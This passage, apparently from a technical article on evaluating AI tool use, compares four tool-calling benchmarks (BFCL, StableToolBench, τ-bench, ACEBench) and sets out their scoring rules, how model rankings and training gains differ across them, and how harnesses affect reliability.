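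The repair therefore removed a penalty for double-checking while still penalizing these mistakes. The same release corrected one expected refund from $8 to $14.50. Banking scores from before version 1.0.1 may be too low for models that make extra lookups, so they are not directly comparable with later scores.

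## The four benchmarks side by side

BFCL, StableToolBench, τ-bench and ACEBench all report a percentage of successes, but they differ in the tasks a model must do and in what counts as success.

| | BFCL | StableToolBench | τ-bench | ACEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | V4 (July 2025) | MirrorAPI (March 2025) | τ³-bench (March 2026) | first release (January 2025), corrected October 2025 |
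| Tasks | 5,106 | 765 | 375 | 1,023 in English, 1,017 in Chinese |
| Source of tools | experts, companies, open-source projects | RapidAPI marketplace | designed for four service domains | mostly written by language models |
| What answers calls | nothing, a program or the live web | stored responses or a model imitating the service | programs with a database | nothing, or a program in Agent tasks |
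| Who plays the user | one message or a script | one message | a language model | one message, a recording or a language model |
| Turns and steps | from one call to several turns of many steps | one turn, many steps | many turns, many steps | mostly one step; many in Agent tasks |
| Scorer | syntax-tree matching, state check, short answers | LLM judge | mainly checks of the final state and required text | matching, fixed sentences, state check |
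| Headline measure | weighted average of five parts | solvable pass rate | success rate and pass^k | weighted average of three parts |
| Main known fault | the scripted user never answers a question | scores change with the judge, and tool responses may be false | wrong reference answers, and scores that change with the simulated user | exact wording required, and only 50 Agent tasks per language |

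The τ³-bench count of 375 tasks comes from Harbor's *sierra-research/tau3-bench*, a page for running the benchmark. The airline, retail and telecom domains account for 278 of them, which leaves 97 for banking.

### One cancellation under four protocols

Suppose a customer writes "Cancel my order" and the model has a tool called `cancel_order(order_id)`. τ-bench's retail tasks include cancellations, according to *CAST* (2026), and the other benchmarks could include a similar request. The table applies each benchmark's scoring rules to four things the model might do. The model has the order number unless the table says otherwise, and it completes the cancellation if it can.

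| Test | Cancels at once | Asks for confirmation | Number missing: asks for it | Looks up the order first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL single-turn | pass | fail | not tested | fail |
| BFCL multi-turn | depends on the task | fail | no credit for asking | pass |
| StableToolBench | probably pass | probably fail | not tested | probably pass |
| τ-bench retail | depends on the task | pass | pass | pass |
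| ACEBench Normal and Special | pass | fail | fail without the fixed sentence | fail |
| ACEBench Agent | pass | depends on the task | depends on the task | pass |

In BFCL's multi-turn tests, a model that cancels an order immediately passes if the reference solution contains only the cancellation. If the reference solution also looks up the order, a model that skips the lookup fails, because it must have received the same information. When the order number is missing, the model gets no credit for asking for it, because the checker skips that turn.

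In τ-bench, a model that cancels an order without getting the confirmation the policy requires often still passes. It fails if the customer has been instructed to change the request when asked to confirm, or if it records the wrong cancellation reason. If the order has already shipped, the correct outcome may be to leave it unchanged. If the customer doesn't know the order number, the model can find the order through the customer's account.

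In ACEBench, the result of asking the user for missing information depends on the part of the benchmark. In a Special item, "What is your order number?" fails because the model must name the missing parameter in a fixed sentence. The same question can get an answer in Agent tasks with a simulated user, but not in those where the user speaks only once.

The extra call in the table only reads data. An extra call that changes data, such as one that cancels a second order, would fail the state checks in BFCL, τ-bench and ACEBench. StableToolBench might miss it, because its simulated services keep no record of orders and its judge may see only a satisfactory final answer.

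A model loses points in most of these benchmarks for asking before it takes an irreversible action, but not in τ-bench. None of the four reliably fails a model for cancelling something without permission.

### Do rankings carry over?

In *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling*, Fang, Cai and colleagues (2025) compared models on τ-bench, τ²-bench and the English version of ACEBench. The table shows the five closed models and the four open ones with more than 100 billion parameters. The τ-bench and τ²-bench scores are simple averages over each benchmark's domains.

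| Model | τ-bench (%) | τ²-bench (%) | ACEBench Agent (%) | ACEBench overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.2 | 80.1 | 32.5 | 72.2 |
| o3 | 61.2 | 67.7 | 63.3 | 78.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 62.6 | 64.3 | 65.0 | 77.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 56.9 | 58.5 | 39.1 | 70.2 |
| o4-mini | 58.2 | 57.6 | 60.0 | 77.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.0 | 56.3 | 42.5 | 76.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.4 | 50.2 | 63.4 | 78.2 |
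| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 53.1 | 49.8 | 40.8 | 69.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58.5 | 46.9 | 50.8 | 76.0 |

A rank correlation is 1 when two tests rank models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. For these nine models, the correlation is 0.18 between τ²-bench and ACEBench's overall score, and 0.63 between τ-bench and τ²-bench, which share two domains. Adding the study's nine smaller open models raises the correlation between τ²-bench and ACEBench to about 0.75. Both benchmarks separate strong models from weak ones, but they rank the strong models differently.

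GPT-5 has the largest discrepancy, with 96.7% in τ²-bench's telecom domain but 32.5% on ACEBench's Agent tasks, half of Kimi K2's score. Chance can't account for a gap that large, even with only 50 tasks. Fang and colleagues don't explain it, but GPT-5 may have had trouble with ACEBench's text format for calls, or it may have asked questions in tasks where nobody answers.

A model trained for tool calling can have scores that are just as uneven. *From Failure to Mastery* (2026) reports that Llama-xLAM-2-8B, which led Kovalenko and Redchych's official BFCL multi-turn ranking, got only 6.5% of BFCL's web search questions right. In Fang and colleagues' results, it scored 11.4% in the telecom domain and zero on ACEBench's Special items.

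BFCL ranks can also differ from results on tools that run on real servers. Guo, Xu and colleagues, in *MCP-AgentBench*, built a test with 188 tools on 33 servers that use the Model Context Protocol. They argue that BFCL can misrepresent practical ability, citing usage reports in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet does better than GPT-4o on complex tool tasks. They did not run BFCL themselves, but their scores can be set beside the BFCL multi-turn scores that Crouse and colleagues report for three of the same models:

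| Model | BFCL multi-turn (%) | MCP-AgentBench, prompted calling (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 50.0 | 27.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 | 49.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 29.9 | 52.3 |

The order is reversed. Three older models are too few to establish a general pattern, and the tests differ in more than their tools. MCP-AgentBench gives the model one self-contained message, uses only servers that keep no state between tasks, and has an LLM judge mark the final answer. BFCL's multi-turn tests require the model to keep track of changes over several messages. A developer whose product mostly looks things up on stateless servers would learn more from MCP-AgentBench.

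### Do training gains carry over?

*Synthesize and Reward*, a June 2026 study, trained four small models on about 13,500 examples from 20 simulated services. One version of each model learned by imitating the examples, and another by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewarded valid calls, the right tools and correct arguments, and penalised excessive calls. The table gives average scores for BFCL's multi-turn tests and τ²-bench.

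| Model | BFCL: untrained (%) | BFCL: imitation (%) | BFCL: reinforcement (%) | τ²: untrained (%) | τ²: imitation (%) | τ²: reinforcement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18.8 | 26.2 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 19.6 | 28.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.0 | 22.4 | 26.9 | 25.8 | 11.5 | 29.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1 | 22.5 | 16.8 | 15.0 | 15.2 | 21.8 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 33.4 | 29.0 | 33.5 | 24.9 | 19.6 | 31.3 |

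Reinforcement learning raised every score, but the size of a model's gain on BFCL was a poor guide to its gain on τ²-bench. Granite gained 6.4 points on τ²-bench but almost nothing on BFCL. Imitation raised Qwen3-4B's BFCL score by 7.4 points and lowered its τ²-bench score by 5.4. For Qwen2.5-7B, imitation did better than reinforcement learning on BFCL but worse on τ²-bench. The smallest τ²-bench gains, about 3.5 points, are weak evidence, because an average over one run of its three domains has a standard error of nearly three points.

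Changes to the reward also moved the two scores in opposite directions. Trained without the reward for correct argument values, Qwen3-4B scored 1.6 points higher on BFCL and 4.2 lower on τ²-bench. Without the reward for valid calls, it scored 5.2 points lower on BFCL and 2.1 higher on τ²-bench.

Crouse and colleagues compared several training methods on one model, Llama-3.1-8B. DiGiT-TC is their own method, which generates training conversations from descriptions of tools.

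| Training | BFCL multi-turn (%) | ACEBench multi-turn (%) | τ-bench retail (%) | τ-bench airline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 | 24.0 | 6.1 | 26.0 |
| ToolDial | 12.3 | 30.0 | 10.4 | 20.0 |
| Toucan | 15.0 | 41.0 | 18.3 | 18.0 |
| MAS | 31.4 | 48.0 | 21.7 | 10.0 |
| DiGiT-TC | 35.5 | 46.0 | 14.7 | 23.0 |
| ToolACE-MT | 40.3 | 51.0 | 25.2 | 16.0 |

All five methods improved the model on BFCL, ACEBench and the retail tasks but made it worse on the airline tasks. The scoring probably explains the drop. A program that does nothing scores 38% on the original airline tasks and 6% on the retail ones, and the untrained model also scores about 6% on retail. The untrained model may have passed many airline tasks only because it failed to change anything, and a model that has learned to make calls would lose some of those passes. The lower airline scores therefore may not mean that the training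 damaged the model.

The gains in Fang and colleagues' study carried over better. They built more than 1,000 simulated domains, each with its own database, and trained models called AgentScaler in them. The 30-billion-parameter version scored higher than its base model in all five τ-bench and τ²-bench domains, and its overall ACEBench score rose from 67.2% to 75.7%. But its score on the Special items fell from 86.7% to 82.7%, and the 4-billion-parameter version's fell from 84.7% to 76.7%. Practice at completing requests seems to have made these two models slightly worse at reporting faulty ones. The training environments also resembled the tests, as Fang and colleagues noticed that the databases and code they generated for τ-bench's domains closely matched the official ones.

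A method can beat a baseline on StableToolBench but lose to it on BFCL's single-turn tests. In *ParaTool*, Yu, Meng and colleagues (2026) retrained ToolLLaMA on Llama-3.1-8B and compared it with the same base model given the tools' documentation in its prompt. ToolLLaMA scored higher on StableToolBench (65.4% to 56.1%) but lower on BFCL's curated tasks (72.5% to 89.6%). BFCL was harder for ToolLLaMA because it had to retrieve its tools from the full collection. But it also scored 16 points lower on the curated parallel tasks, which require no choice of tool, so retrieval is only part of the reason.

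The ranking of two trained models can also reverse from one benchmark to another. *EnvACE* (2026) reports that its model trailed EnvScaler-8B by about one point on BFCL V4 but led it by 3.8 points on τ²-bench. *Agent-World* (2026) finds that a model trained in simulated environments did well on τ²-bench and poorly on BFCL V4. A claim that a method improves "tool use" in general needs results from more than one of these benchmarks.

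### Why scores from different papers do not belong in one column

Three studies tested Qwen3-8B, without further training, on BFCL's multi-turn conversations:

| Study | Base version (%) | Average of four versions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| *Synthesize and Reward* | 30.5 | 26.0 |
| Crouse and colleagues | 42.5 | 37.0 |
| Kovalenko and Redchych | 46.5–52.0 | 41.4 |

The averages differ by more than 15 points, while chance typically causes differences of two or three points between runs. The studies may have used different calling formats, reasoning settings or releases of the harness. *Synthesize and Reward* raised the model's score to 26.9% by training it. If the papers' scores were listed in one column, that trained model would appear ten points worse than the untrained one in Crouse and colleagues' paper, even though two of the papers come from IBM and share several authors.

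Changing the version of the tasks has a similar effect. In Fang and colleagues' table, GPT-5 scored 44.0% on the original airline tasks and 62.6% on τ²-bench's airline tasks. Scores also rose when Cuadron and colleagues corrected the faulty tasks, and they are higher on *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a subset that leaves such tasks out. Changing only the simulated user can also change a score.

The harness can affect scores more than any of these. Qwen3.5-4B went from first to last of 11 models on the airline tasks when Yano and colleagues counted empty and malformed responses as failures. How a model makes calls also matters. In MCP-AgentBench, Qwen3-235B led all models with prompted calling, at 64.7%, but fell to 40.2% with native calling, partly because it often answered without making a call.

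Running more tasks doesn't solve this problem. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed nine agent benchmarks, including τ-bench's airline tasks, in which researchers had run models inside different harnesses. They estimated how reliably each benchmark ranks the models themselves:

reliability = *V*_model / (*V*_model + *V*_task/*t* + *V*_harness/*h* + *V*_rest/(*t* × *h*))

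Here *t* is the number of tasks and *h* the number of harnesses. *V*_model is the variance from lasting differences between models. *V*_task and *V*_harness measure how much a model's advantage depends on the particular tasks and harness, and *V*_rest is the remaining variation. As *t* grows, the terms divided by *t* shrink towards zero, but *V*_harness/*h* stays the same. If one harness suits one model unusually well, adding tasks in that harness only measures the same advantage more precisely.

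Reliability for ranking models ranged from 0.15 to 0.84 across the nine benchmarks, and adding unlimited similar tasks would have raised it by at most about 0.10. Reliability was at least 0.93 for ranking fixed combinations of a model and a harness. A company that will deploy one of these combinations can therefore trust the rankings more than a company that plans to put the model in its own software.

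Hardy and colleagues also compared their rankings with scores from BFCL V4 and τ²-bench, using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders. Rankings by simple average over the nine benchmarks agreed weakly with BFCL (0.43) and τ²-bench (0.33). Agreement rose to 0.71 and 0.87 after they separated lasting differences between models from the effects of tasks and harnesses. These figures are very uncertain because only seven models had BFCL scores and six had τ²-bench scores.

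*UniToolCall* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes some of the differences between benchmarks by converting seven public ones to a single format for requests, calls, results and answers, and scoring them all by the same rules. These rules compare a model's calls with reference calls, so they can't replace τ-bench's check of the database. The more lenient version of the rules accepts text arguments that are similar enough to the reference, so a long argument with one wrong word can pass.

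### Choosing a benchmark

BFCL's single-turn tests best suit a developer who wants to know whether a model fills in arguments correctly. They take little compute to run and need no second model. ACEBench's atom items are a useful addition because they separate errors by argument type. In both cases, the developer should read a sample of the failures, since the accepted answers may omit a reasonable value.

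StableToolBench offers the widest choice of tools for testing work with many unfamiliar APIs. Yu and colleagues count 2,098 tools in its 765 tasks. Some models may already know these APIs, though, because Fang and colleagues took some of their training tools from ToolBench, and other developers may have done the same. Live API-Bench is a better choice if the answers must be true as well as plausible, because its tools query real databases.

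Developers can use ACEBench's Special items to test how a model handles faulty requests, as long as they remember that the prompt includes a warning about the possible faults. Liu and Han's decision accuracy is a better measure than BFCL's official score of whether a model correctly chooses between acting and holding back.

τ³-bench is the closest match for testing reliable service under a policy. Its banking domain is the most useful for comparing leading models, and its telecom domain suits companies whose customers must carry out part of a repair themselves. The tester should run each task several times, using the same simulated user for every model, and report pass^k. They should also read some of the passing conversations to check that the model followed the policy.
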